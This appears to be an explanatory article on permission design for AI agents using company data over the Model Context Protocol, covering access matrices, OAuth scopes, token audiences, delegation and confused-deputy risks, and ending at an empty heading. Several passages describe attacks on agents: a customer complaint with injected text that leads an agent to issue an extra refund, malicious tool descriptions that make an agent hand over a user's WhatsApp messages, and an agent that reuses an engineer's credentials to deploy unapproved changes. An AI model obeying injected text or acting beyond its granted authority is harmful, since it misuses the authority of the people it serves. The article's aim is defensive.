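# Fine-grained permissions for AI agents that use company data through standard tool interfaces

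## How AI agents reach company data, and what a permission is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) carries out a task by choosing and making calls to other software. Companies connect agents to their order systems, customer databases, mailboxes and code. An employee asks for something in ordinary words, and the agent looks up the records and changes them if needed. Companies now usually make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and use what a company's systems offer. Permissions determine which operations an agent may perform over such a connection, on which data, and under which conditions.

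Suppose Maya, a customer support clerk at an online shop, works with an AI agent that helps with complaints. The agent has three tools. A tool is a named operation that another program carries out on request. `search_orders` finds orders by customer or order number. `issue_refund(order, amount)` sends money back to the customer for one order. `run_sql` runs any query written in SQL, the common language of databases, on the shop's customer database. A tool call is a request that names one tool and gives its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with order 1042 and an amount of $40.

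### From the model to the database

MCP divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application Maya has open, which runs the agent and holds the conversation. The host creates one client for each outside system, and that client sends the agent's requests and returns the answers. A server offers tools and runs them on a data source such as the shop's database. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one server, and the full conversation stays with the host. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the server receives a refund request without the exchange that led to it.

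Before anything else can happen, the client asks the server for a list of its tools. The entry for refunds might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pay back part or all of one order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order", "amount"]
  }
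}
```

The host puts this description in front of the model. If the model then settles on a refund, it produces the tool's name and the arguments, and the client sends them to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "1042", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

A real request also includes metadata, such as the protocol version, and usually an access token, a short-lived credential that the server uses to determine on whose authority the request is made. The server issues the refund and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's input.

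So the model never accesses the database directly. It produces text, which ordinary software turns into a request. Ordinary software can also stop the request, so a permission check belongs at this step, outside the model. The check compares each request with the company's set of rules, called its policy, and allows or refuses it. The `inputSchema` in the listing can't replace this check because it only fixes the form of a call, such as requiring the amount to be a number. It doesn't determine whether a clerk like Maya may refund that much.

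### Where the standard came from

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released MCP in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* complained that every new data source needed its own custom connector. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty data sources this way takes two hundred connectors, while a shared standard reduces that to thirty pieces of software, one for each application and each data source. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the nonprofit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

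Use has grown very fast since. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) counted more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's programming kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure, and *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level. That ratio comes without a base figure, though, and the January level may have been tiny. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers in July and that millions of people used them every day.

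### A decision on a request

A permission, in the sense that matters here, is a decision on a request, and the request has four parts. The principal is the person, program or account in whose name someone makes the request. The operation is what the request would do, and the resource is what it would do it to. The conditions are everything else that bears on the answer, such as the amount, the date or what has happened before. Written as a function:

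decision(principal, operation, resource, conditions) = allow or refuse

In the call above, the principal is Maya, the operation is a refund, the resource is order 1042, and the conditions include the $40 amount and the day the customer paid.

The oldest general model of this uses only the first three parts. The computer scientist Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described an access matrix: a table with a row for each party that may act (Lampson's word is "domain"), a column for each object that needs protecting, and in each cell the rights that the one has over the other. For the shop, a corner of the matrix might look like this:

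| | Order records | Refund records | Card numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | read | read, create | none |
| Support supervisor | read, change | read, create | none |
| Payment program | read | read | read |

To decide a request, the check finds the row and the column and looks for the requested right in the cell where they meet. For example, Maya may create a refund but may not read a card number. One of the rows belongs to a program. Lampson allowed for this, arguing that the reasons for protecting users from one another's malice and errors are just as strong for programs.

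Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems don't store the whole matrix. A system can store it by rows, giving each party a list of what it may reach; Lampson calls the items on this list capabilities. Or it can store it by columns, giving each object an access control list of those who may use it. Both hold the same information, but the shop can more easily look up what Maya can reach if the matrix is stored by rows, and who can reach the card numbers if it is stored by columns.

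The matrix can't express the fourth part of the request. "Create" in Maya's cell covers a $4 refund and a $4,000 refund alike. Lampson saw the need for something more general, and let the owner of an object attach a procedure that decides on access and keeps its own records to do so. The same paper includes an exercise on how an instructor could write a grading program that gives each student's program at most three tries. The grading program must refuse the fourth try, even though it is the same request as the third, because the student's program has already had three.

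### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether to grant it. Lampson's paper illustrates authentication with an imagined system in which programs communicate only by messages. When program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system adds the sender's name to the front of the message, and the sender cannot change it. The receiver can therefore be certain who sent the message, but it must still decide whether to grant the sender's request.

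There are two common ways to write down that second decision. In role-based access control, rights belong to roles, and people get them by holding a role. If every support clerk may issue refunds and Maya is a support clerk, Maya may issue refunds. This is easy to run, because a new clerk needs only the role. Attribute-based access control decides each request from facts about the principal, the resource and the circumstances. For example, it might check that the customer lives in the region Maya looks after and that the amount is under a limit. This allows much finer distinctions, but somebody has to keep all those facts correct, and it is harder to see at a glance who can do what.

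The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, warns that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often lack any role-based enforcement, even to distinguish reading a record from deleting one. The agency doesn't say how many, and it issued the guidance two months before a revision of the protocol tightened authorization. The revised specification still leaves much open. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server to "implement proper access controls", but leaves a shop to decide what is proper for its refunds.

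### What the shop wants to allow

Maya's shop has worked it out as follows.

| Tool | Requests the shop wants to allow |
|---|---|
| `search_orders` | Orders from customers in Maya's region |
| `issue_refund` | Refunds of up to $100 on orders from Maya's region that the customer paid for in the last 30 days, as long as all refunds on an order together stay within the price paid |
| `run_sql` | Queries that only read, and only the order and contact records of customers in Maya's region; never card numbers |

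Anything else the check should refuse. A refund above $100 is a matter for the supervisor.

Suppose order 1042 is a $60 coat that a customer in Maya's region paid for last week. The permission check should allow a $40 refund but reject a $400 one, which exceeds the coat's price. It should also reject a second $40 refund, because the two together exceed the price. Since both $40 calls have identical arguments, the check needs a record of earlier refunds to tell them apart.

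The line for `run_sql` is awkward in another way. The name `issue_refund` identifies the operation, but what `run_sql` does depends on the text passed as its argument. One string reads a single order and another deletes every order the shop has taken. A check based only on the tool's name can allow both or refuse both.

All of these limits rest on a principle that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) named least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. How small that set is depends on what counts as the job. Maya's job covers every customer in the region, but the agent's job this morning may be one complaint about one coat, which requires reading one order and refunding at most $60. If the agent gets all of Maya's privileges, it has far more than its task requires.

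The NSA describes a case involving the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. Users gave the tools blanket access to act on their behalf, which could mean reading and writing in all of their repositories, private and public. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy sensitive material from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user knowing.

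### Why an honest user is not enough

This matters even if Maya is honest and careful. A clerk who wouldn't steal from the shop won't ask an agent to do it, but the agent may still do things she didn't intend. Ordinary software carries less of this risk, because a program that Maya starts does more or less what she and its programmers meant it to do.

A language model, however, works from one long text. The host combines Maya's request, the tool descriptions and whatever the tools have returned, and the model can't reliably tell which words carry Maya's authority. Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer might add a few lines to a complaint telling the shop's agent to refund another order as well. When Maya asks the agent to deal with the complaint, it may issue both refunds. Models often ignore such text,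 but not always, and the customer can keep trying.

The text needn't come from a customer, either. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one agent to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. Wording in the malicious server's tool descriptions was enough to make the agent hand over the user's messages without notifying the user. To hide the attack better, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it later.

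A request can't be trusted just because its principal can. The injected refund comes from Maya's own agent and carries her real authority, so authentication correctly succeeds. Security researchers call a program that an outsider misleads in this way a confused deputy. Lampson's receiver would find the correct number at the head of the message, even though the request was the customer's idea. A permission check can't detect where the idea came from, but it can compare the call with the shop's table. A $400 refund fails that check whoever thought of it. The shop would pay an injected $40 refund on a recent order from Maya's region, because it meets every condition in the table.

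## Access tokens and scopes in the Model Context Protocol

The shop's permission check has to know on whose behalf a call is made before it can compare a refund with the table. When the client and server communicate over a network, the access token in each request provides this information. The client gets the token through OAuth, a family of internet standards that let a program use someone's account at a service without learning the password. *Authorization*, part of version 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), gives the rules for getting the token. MCP names its versions by date, and the project released this one on July 28, 2026.

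Maya's MCP client and the shop's MCP server work with a third program, an authorization server, which signs Maya in and issues the token. Under MCP's earliest OAuth rules, the MCP server issued tokens itself. In June 2025, the rules moved both tokens and logins to a separate authorization server (Parecki, 2025), so the shop's MCP server, which pays refunds, no longer has to handle Maya's password.

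### From a refusal to a token

Maya opens the agent for the first time and asks about order 1042. The client has no token yet and sends the request without one, which is the normal way to start. The server answers with status code 401, meaning that the request lacks valid credentials:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
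                         scope="orders:read"
```

The reply gives the address of a file that describes the server, and it names the permission that the request needs. The file is short:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.shop.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["orders:read"]
}
```

The client has now identified the authorization server where Maya has to sign in. It fetches a second file, this time from that server, with the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to check that the issuer named in the file exactly matches the server it identified. Without that check, an attacker could publish a file that combines a legitimate server's name with the attacker's own addresses.

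The MCP server supplies the authorization server's address, so nobody has to type it in and the agent doesn't have to guess it. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, counts this as a defense against an attacker who talks the agent into using the wrong authorization server. The defense works only if the MCP server is trustworthy, because a malicious one can list any address, including one inside the company's network that outsiders can't reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore advises clients to require encrypted connections and block private addresses.

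The authorization server must also identify the program making the request, so that it can show Maya the program's name and send its response to the right place. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) ranks the ways to do this. If the shop registered the program in advance, the program uses the ID it received then. If not, its ID can be the web address of a file where its maker publishes its name and return addresses. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which was still a draft in July, defines this file. An older option lets a program register itself on the spot. MCP now discourages this option, and its removal is planned for a later version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

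The authorization server requires the return address in the request to exactly match one in the program's published file. This prevents an attacker who uses a well-known program's ID from having the server's response sent to another website. The protection is weaker for programs on a laptop, which usually give `localhost`, the machine itself, as their return address, because the published file can't prove which program on the machine is listening.

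Next the client opens Maya's browser at the authorization server, where she signs in and approves the request. (A company can also make this decision centrally.) The browser doesn't receive the token. It carries a one-time code back to the client, and the client exchanges the code for the token directly. Someone who intercepts the code on its way could try to exchange it first. MCP prevents this with PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange. At the start, the client makes up a random secret *v* and sends only its hash:

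c = SHA-256(v)

To get the token, the client must present *v* itself. The authorization server hashes it and checks that the result equals *c*. A thief who has the code, and even *c*, can't compute *v* from them. If the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE, the client must stop.

PKCE does not protect a code that the client itself sends to the wrong server. A client deals with many authorization servers over time, and an attacker who runs one of them may trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued, along with *v*. Version 2026-07-28 requires clients to guard against this mix-up attack. Before opening the browser, the client records which authorization server it expects an answer from. When the answer comes, it compares that record with the `iss` field, which names the issuer, and drops the code if the two differ. The protection is incomplete because authorization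 servers *should* send `iss` but are not required to. If a server neither sends `iss` nor advertises it, the client goes ahead without the check.

### A token for one server

Both the sign-in request and the exchange of the code contain a `resource` parameter with the address of the shop's MCP server. The authorization server writes this address into the token as its audience, the server at which the token is valid. Tokens come in several formats, and a common one is signed JSON. Decoded, Maya's might look like this:

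```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

`sub` is the principal, `aud` is the audience, and `exp` is the token's expiry time. On every request, the MCP server must check that the token is valid and that `aud` is the server's own address.

Suppose Maya also connects the agent to a parcel-tracking server that another company runs and that accepts the same logins. The client must send that server a token. If the token didn't specify an audience, a dishonest operator could present it to the shop's server and read orders as Maya. An audience lets the shop's server detect that the token was issued for a different address and reject it. In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to send the parameter to prevent this misuse.

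An authorization server may still ignore the parameter. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that the binding works only if the authorization server supports it, but requires clients to send the parameter regardless. The audience also doesn't stop a thief who copies Maya's token from using it at the shop's own server until it expires, so authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens.

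An MCP server sometimes has to call another service. For example, the shop's server might need the payment provider to send Maya's customer the money. The server must not forward the token it got from Maya's client, and has to get a separate one from the provider's authorization server. The Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for this ban. A forwarded token can get around limits that depend on who is calling, such as a cap on requests per minute. It also makes the provider's logs show a different caller from the one that sent the request. And if the server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief can use a stolen token to get data out through the server.

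A separate token can still leave a risk if the MCP server uses one fixed client ID at the other service for all its users and their programs. Once Maya has approved that ID, the other service may remember her approval and skip the consent screen. An attacker who registers a program with the MCP server and gets Maya to follow a link could then obtain access in her name without her being asked. This is another case of the confused deputy, with the MCP server as the deputy. MCP requires such a server to get Maya's consent for each new program before sending her to the other service.

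### What a scope is

These steps establish that the request is made with Maya's authority and that the token was issued for this server. The token's scopes determine what the agent may do there.

A scope is a string in an access token that stands for a permission, such as `orders:read`. OAuth defines no structure within the string, so software treats `orders:read` as a single name, even though people read it as a resource and an operation. The string `blue` would work equally well if the authorization server and the MCP server both used it for the same permission.

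Write S for the set of scopes in the token and R(call) for the set that the server requires for a particular call. The call passes the scope check if

R(call) ⊆ S

The token must contain every scope that the call requires. Some systems rank their scopes, so that `admin` includes `orders:read`. The server must then accept the broader scope in place of the narrower one.

The token above allows a call to `search_orders` if that tool requires `orders:read`, but not a call to `issue_refund` if that tool requires `refunds:create`. Of the four parts of a request, the token supplies the principal, and a scope usually covers an operation on a kind of resource. The token doesn't specify the individual order or the conditions.

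A call that passes the scope check also needs further authorization. `orders:read` lets the agent read orders on Maya's behalf, but Maya may see only those from one region. The Model Context Protocol lists it as a common mistake to rely on the token's scopes without further authorization logic on the server.

Products define their own scope names, so servers from two companies might use different names for the same permissions. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes an MCP server by the software company WunderGraph that uses several layers of scopes. A client needs `mcp:connect` to connect, `mcp:tools:read` to list the tools and `mcp:tools:call` to call any of them. It also needs a scope for the particular tool it calls, such as `employees:read`.

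### A read, then a write

The agent has found order 1042, and Maya asks it to refund $40. The client calls `issue_refund` with the token it has, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:create",
                         resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
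                         error_description="Refunds need an additional permission"
```

This time the token is valid but doesn't cover the call. The client returns to the authorization server for a token with more scopes, then repeats the call. This is step-up authorization, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced that November. The server should list every missing scope in one reply. Otherwise, Maya might have to approve scopes one at a time for a single refund.

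If a client requests only the scope named in the server's reply, its new token can lack other scopes it still needs. Soormally found this problem with a sample client from the official TypeScript SDK. The client read employee data with `employees:read`, then tried to change a record, and the server asked for `employees:write`. The SDK requested only that scope, so the new token could write but not read. The next read failed, the client requested `employees:read` again, and that token could not write. The cycle repeated endlessly, with the browser opening for a new approval each time.

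The cause was a disagreement over who should keep track of the old scopes. The Model Context Protocol (2025) had recommended that servers repeat the scopes a client already had along with the new one. WunderGraph's server listed only what the call needed, as the older OAuth standard describes, and the client took this for the complete list. Version 2026-07-28 gives the job to the client. The server names what the call requires, and the client adds it to everything it has requested before:

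new request = earlier requests ∪ R(call)

That ends the loop, but it also means that a session's authority tends to grow. Here is how Maya's day might go:

| Time | Call | The server requires | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | `search_orders` | `orders:read` | `orders:read` |
| 10:00 | `issue_refund` | `refunds:create` | `orders:read`, `refunds:create` |
| 11:00 | `run_sql` | `database:query` | `orders:read`, `refunds:create`, `database:query` |
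| 15:00 | `search_orders` | `orders:read` | `orders:read`, `refunds:create`, `database:query` |

The server requested as little permission as possible each time, but by three in the afternoon the agent can issue refunds and query the database even when it is only looking up an order. If it then reads a complaint containing an injected refund request, its token already authorizes the refund. At nine o'clock, the same text would have led to a 403 response and a browser window asking Maya to allow refunds, and she might have wondered why a question about an order required that.

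Keeping the old scopes is useful because an agent may work for hours across several systems. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) says this rule and refresh tokens, which let a client replace an expired token without another sign-in, help make such long tasks practical. But the rules describe how to add a scope and include no step for giving one up. OAuth lets a client ask for fewer scopes when it refreshes a token, and a client could also keep separate tokens for reading and for refunds, but MCP doesn't require either.

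The initial request can be too broad as well. If the 401 reply names no scope, the client asks for every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this as compatible with least privilege because the authorization server and the user can still decide what to grant. But Maya would have to judge a list of technical names before the agent had done anything, which is a lot to expect of her. The approach works only if the server keeps the list short, as the protocol intends. When a server asks for an additional scope, the same document recommends including related scopes that commonly work together, which saves the user some interruptions but gives the agent authority that no call has needed yet.

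Dissanayaka's more basic objection is that step-up authorization assumes the user knows why the program is requesting more access. When an app requests someone's photos, that person has usually just pressed a button that needs them. An agent chooses its own next call, perhaps hundreds of calls after the user's last approval, so a valid grant doesn't show that the user wanted that particular call.

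It's also unclear how many clients and servers use the mechanism. In February 2026, gurudatta-stripe (2026) reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the code editor Cursor offered no way to approve an additional scope without logging out and starting over. Someone replied that they had trouble finding any server with such scopes, since all the ones they used granted the permissions of the whole account. This is only one forum thread, but limited adoption would fit with how recently the rules settled.

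### Testing the limit of $100

Authorization is optional in MCP, so whoever builds a server decides whether to support it. The authorization rules apply only to servers that a client reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A local server, which the host starts on Maya's computer and connects to through standard input and output (`stdio`), should take its credentials from its environment instead. If a local server provided `run_sql`, the data it could reach would typically depend on a database password in the server's settings, with no access token or scope involved.

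When a server uses scopes, MCP does not define their names or meanings. A tool's entry in the tool list has no standard field for the scopes the tool requires, so a client may learn which ones it needs only when the server refuses a call. There is also no standard field for limiting a scope to particular database rows or to an amount of money.

Like "create" in the access matrix, the scope `refunds:create` covers refunds of any size, so it can't express "refund up to $100". The shop could invent `refunds:create:100`, but the number is only part of the name and has no effect unless somebody programs the server to treat it as a limit.

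The protocol offers a better route, because a server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments. The shop could define two scopes and choose between them by the amount:

R(issue_refund, amount) = {`refunds:small`} if amount ≤ 100, and {`refunds:large`} if amount > 100

A $40 refund now passes with `refunds:small`. A $400 refund gets a 403 reply that names `refunds:large`, and the client requests that scope from the authorization server. If the server requires only Maya's approval, she can raise her own limit. The server must be set to refuse clerks `refunds:large` even when they approve the request.

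A supervisor may hold the `refunds:large` scope. Once a $400 refund is approved, that scope stays in the supervisor's token, and a later refund of $4,000 passes the scope check without another request for approval. The limit for small refunds is set in the server's code, so if the shop raises it to $150, every `refunds:small` token already in use immediately permits larger refunds. *Security Best Practices* warns against such silent changes to a scope's meaning.

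The rest of the shop's table can't be expressed as scopes. No additional scope should make the second $40 refund on the coat succeed, so the server has to refuse it outright. An `insufficient_scope` error would lead the client to request more authorization, which couldn't help.

Computing scopes from arguments can work for free-form queries too. WunderGraph does it for GraphQL, a query language in which a program lists the fields it wants. Its customers mark fields in their data model with the scopes needed to read them, and the server works out which scopes each query requires. The shop could treat `run_sql` similarly, so that any query that uses card numbers requires a scope nobody has. Limiting Maya to one region would be harder, because that depends on which rows a query reads, not which fields.

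OAuth has an extension that suits the refund limit better than any list of names. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, issued *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* in 2023 as RFC 9396. In place of a string, or alongside it, the client sends a structured description of what it wants to do, called `authorization_details`. For the shop it might look like this:

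```json
[
  {
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "locations": ["https://mcp.shop.example"],
    "actions": ["create"],
    "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "100.00" }
  }
]
```

The standard requires `type` and defines a few common fields, such as `locations` and `actions`. The shop created the type `shop_refund` and the field `max_amount`, and the authorization server must refuse unknown types. If the server accepts the request, it can show Maya the limit in dollars on the approval page and attach the details to the token. The MCP server reads the limit from the token and compares it with the amount in the call. The details could even name order 1042 and a maximum of $60, which is close to the permission needed to handle the complaint about the coat.

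This is a clear improvement over scopes, but the server still has to do its own check. Each $40 refund is within the $60 limit, so the server needs its record of earlier refunds to catch the second one. It also has to look up when the customer paid. The bigger obstacle is that MCP's authorization rules don't build on RFC 9396. The 403 reply has a field for missing scopes but none for missing details, so an ordinary MCP client couldn't determine what to request. A shop that controls the client and both servers could arrange this privately, but it would have to depart from the common standard.

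### Five versions in 21 months

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer. Its first version did not require authentication for remote servers (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). The protocol added OAuth in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and each version since has changed the rules again. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the latest changes.

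| Version | What changed in authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| 2025-03-26 | First rules based on OAuth 2.1 |
| 2025-06-18 | Separate authorization servers; clients must name the server a token is for |
| 2025-11-25 | Scopes on demand; published client files become the recommended way to identify a program |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients check who issued an answer and add new scopes to old ones; self-registration on its way out |

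Zhou and colleagues suggest that this pace may help explain why practice is so uneven. A server written in early 2025 and not updated since may follow rules that the protocol has replaced three times.

### What researchers found on public servers

Zhou's team, based at Fudan University and Central South University, searched for MCP servers with FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines on the internet, and found 28,715 addresses. The team sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

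Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The lack of authentication is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. The researchers also counted servers by network address, so the same server running at ten addresses could be counted ten times. Of the 1,118 OAuth servers they examined further, 387 were duplicates of this sort.

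The researchers then tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. They obtained nine entries in the public catalog of security vulnerabilities for these findings. But the best-protected servers are largely missing from the sample. The researchers kept only servers at which a program can register itself, 1,118 of the 2,428, because they couldn't automate testing of the others. After removing duplicates, they dropped servers that didn't work and 316 they couldn't reach because of strict company access controls. The most common problem, found in 96.6% of the 119, involved self-registration, which every server in the sample had because the researchers selected for it. The study is good evidence that OAuth alone doesn't make a server safe, but it doesn't show that every MCP server with OAuth has a flaw.

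In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched more widely in July 2026, combining eleven sources that included the search engines, package registries, MCP directories and public records of web certificates. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in four rounds and tested 414 of them by calling them and watching how they behaved. Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

That figure can't be compared directly with the 40.55%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Counted the same way, about 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had no OAuth, which still leaves a sizable gap. Part of the gap may come from the method. A tester without an account can examine a server's behavior much more easily if the server doesn't require one, so the 414 probably lean toward open servers. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in the third round were gone by the fourth, three days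 later, and takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. Another possible explanation is that many were short-lived experiments, like the demonstrations that Zhou's team found.

Both studies describe servers that anyone on the internet can find, and both mostly or entirely predate the rules of July 28. A company's internal servers don't appear in such a search unless something has gone wrong, as in one case that Zhou and colleagues reported. The company had meant to keep its customer-records server internal but had given it no authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

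## Whose authority the agent uses

The open customer-records server that Zhou and colleagues described could not identify who sent a request. A server that checks access tokens can, but the identity it gets depends on whose credential the agent uses. When Maya's support agent refunds $40 on order 1042, it may be using Maya's own rights, rights the shop gave the agent, or an account it shares with other programs.

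### Three ways to give an agent authority

In the simplest arrangement, the agent signs in as Maya and can do everything she can do at work, including refunding a coat and opening her payslip. The log records the refund under her name whether she or the agent made it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a similar scenario. An agent reuses an engineer's credentials to deploy changes that nobody approved, and the logs don't make clear who acted.

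The shop could instead register the agent as a principal of its own, `support-agent`. Because it serves clerks everywhere, it needs access to orders from every region. It can no longer open Maya's payslip, but Maya, who is allowed to see orders from only one region, can now get orders from the others by asking the agent. The log records `support-agent` but not the clerk who asked.

A shared service account belongs to no single person, and several programs use it. Suppose the agent uses the same account, `shop-service`, as the payment program, which reads card numbers. The agent can then read card numbers too, even though neither Maya nor her supervisor is allowed to. The log shows `shop-service` for everything either program does. If the shop changes the account's password to stop the agent, payments stop too.

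Delegation avoids these problems by keeping both names. Maya lets the agent act for her, and the token identifies her as the subject and the agent as the actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create"
}
```

The log can now record that `support-agent` made the refund for `maya`, and the server can check the rights of both. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation to impersonation for anything beyond simple operations. An agent still needs its own rights when it works for no particular user, for example when it looks for late parcels every night. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), recommends that the agent use a separate OAuth flow for such work and authenticate as itself.

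### The intersection rule

A delegated agent should be able to make only those requests that Maya may make, that the agent may make, and that the task needs. With U, A and T for these three sets of requests:

effective authority = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose a customer complains about the coat in order 1042 and mentions that a sister had the same trouble with order 2077, which comes from another region. Maya asks the agent to look into it. Order 1050 belongs to someone else in Maya's region. For these orders and Maya's payslip, the sets are:

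U = {read 1042, refund 1042, read 1050, refund 1050, open payslip}

A = {read 1042, refund 1042, read 1050, refund 1050, read 2077, refund 2077}

T = {read 1042, refund 1042, read 2077}

Combining the first two gives

U ∩ A = {read 1042, refund 1042, read 1050, refund 1050}

and adding the task leaves

U ∩ A ∩ T = {read 1042, refund 1042}

The agent can't read order 2077, even though the task requires it, because Maya isn't allowed to read it. A clerk from that order's region has to read it instead. The agent also can't refund order 1050, although Maya could do so herself, so an injected request for that refund fails.

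The Coalition for Secure AI applies much the same rule to an agent that processes invoices. When the agent acts for a user, every server that handles the request enforces both the agent's scopes and the user's. One sample policy allows a payment only if the actor has the role `invoice-agent`, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and the risk score is below 70.

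T is the hardest of the three sets to write down. The shop already keeps records of what its clerks and agents may do, but Maya gives the task as a sentence. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the task into access requests, but their draft does not specify how. Without T, the rule still protects the payslip and the other region, but the agent could refund order 1050.

Another difficulty arises when an agent serves several people at once, a use case included in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. Suppose Maya and a colleague from another region share a chat with the agent. If the agent uses only the permissions they share, it can't read any orders, because no order belongs to both regions. If it uses the permissions of whoever asked last, the other clerk can read its answers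 in the chat, including those about orders outside that clerk's region.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates the risk of giving a program authority from two sources, using a story Hardy calls nearly true. In the 1970s, customers of Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the operators let it write to any file there, including the billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

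The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler had the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify which one applied to a request. The operating system checked the request against the union of the two authorities, when it should have checked the debugging output against the customer's alone.

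Hardy rejected the obvious fix, having the compiler check the file name, because customers had good reasons to name files in other directories and the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file. The operators instead let a program choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. This worked for the compiler, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file had fourteen "ands" and "ors".

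Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler writes its output only to that file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file therefore can't direct the compiler's output there.

With MCP, either a server or an agent can be the deputy. A server can become one when it acts as an OAuth client to another service, such as the payment provider. Like the compiler, it then has authority that its callers may lack. The token rules described earlier address this case by tying each token to one server, forbidding token forwarding and requiring consent for each new program.

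These rules don't help when something the agent reads misleads it. If injected text leads the agent to request a refund, the request still goes to the right server with a valid token. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials. This prevents injected text from making the model reveal a token, but the agent's software still attaches the token to any call the model produces.

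Hardy's answer would partly help. If Maya starts the task from order 1042 and the agent gets a capability for that order alone, text in the complaint can't make it refund order 1050. But the text could still make the agent issue an undeserved refund on order 1042. The compiler's code at least distinguished the customer's file from its own, whereas the model receives Maya's request and the complaint as one text. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data, such as the complaint, can influence trusted operations, such as the refund.

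### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

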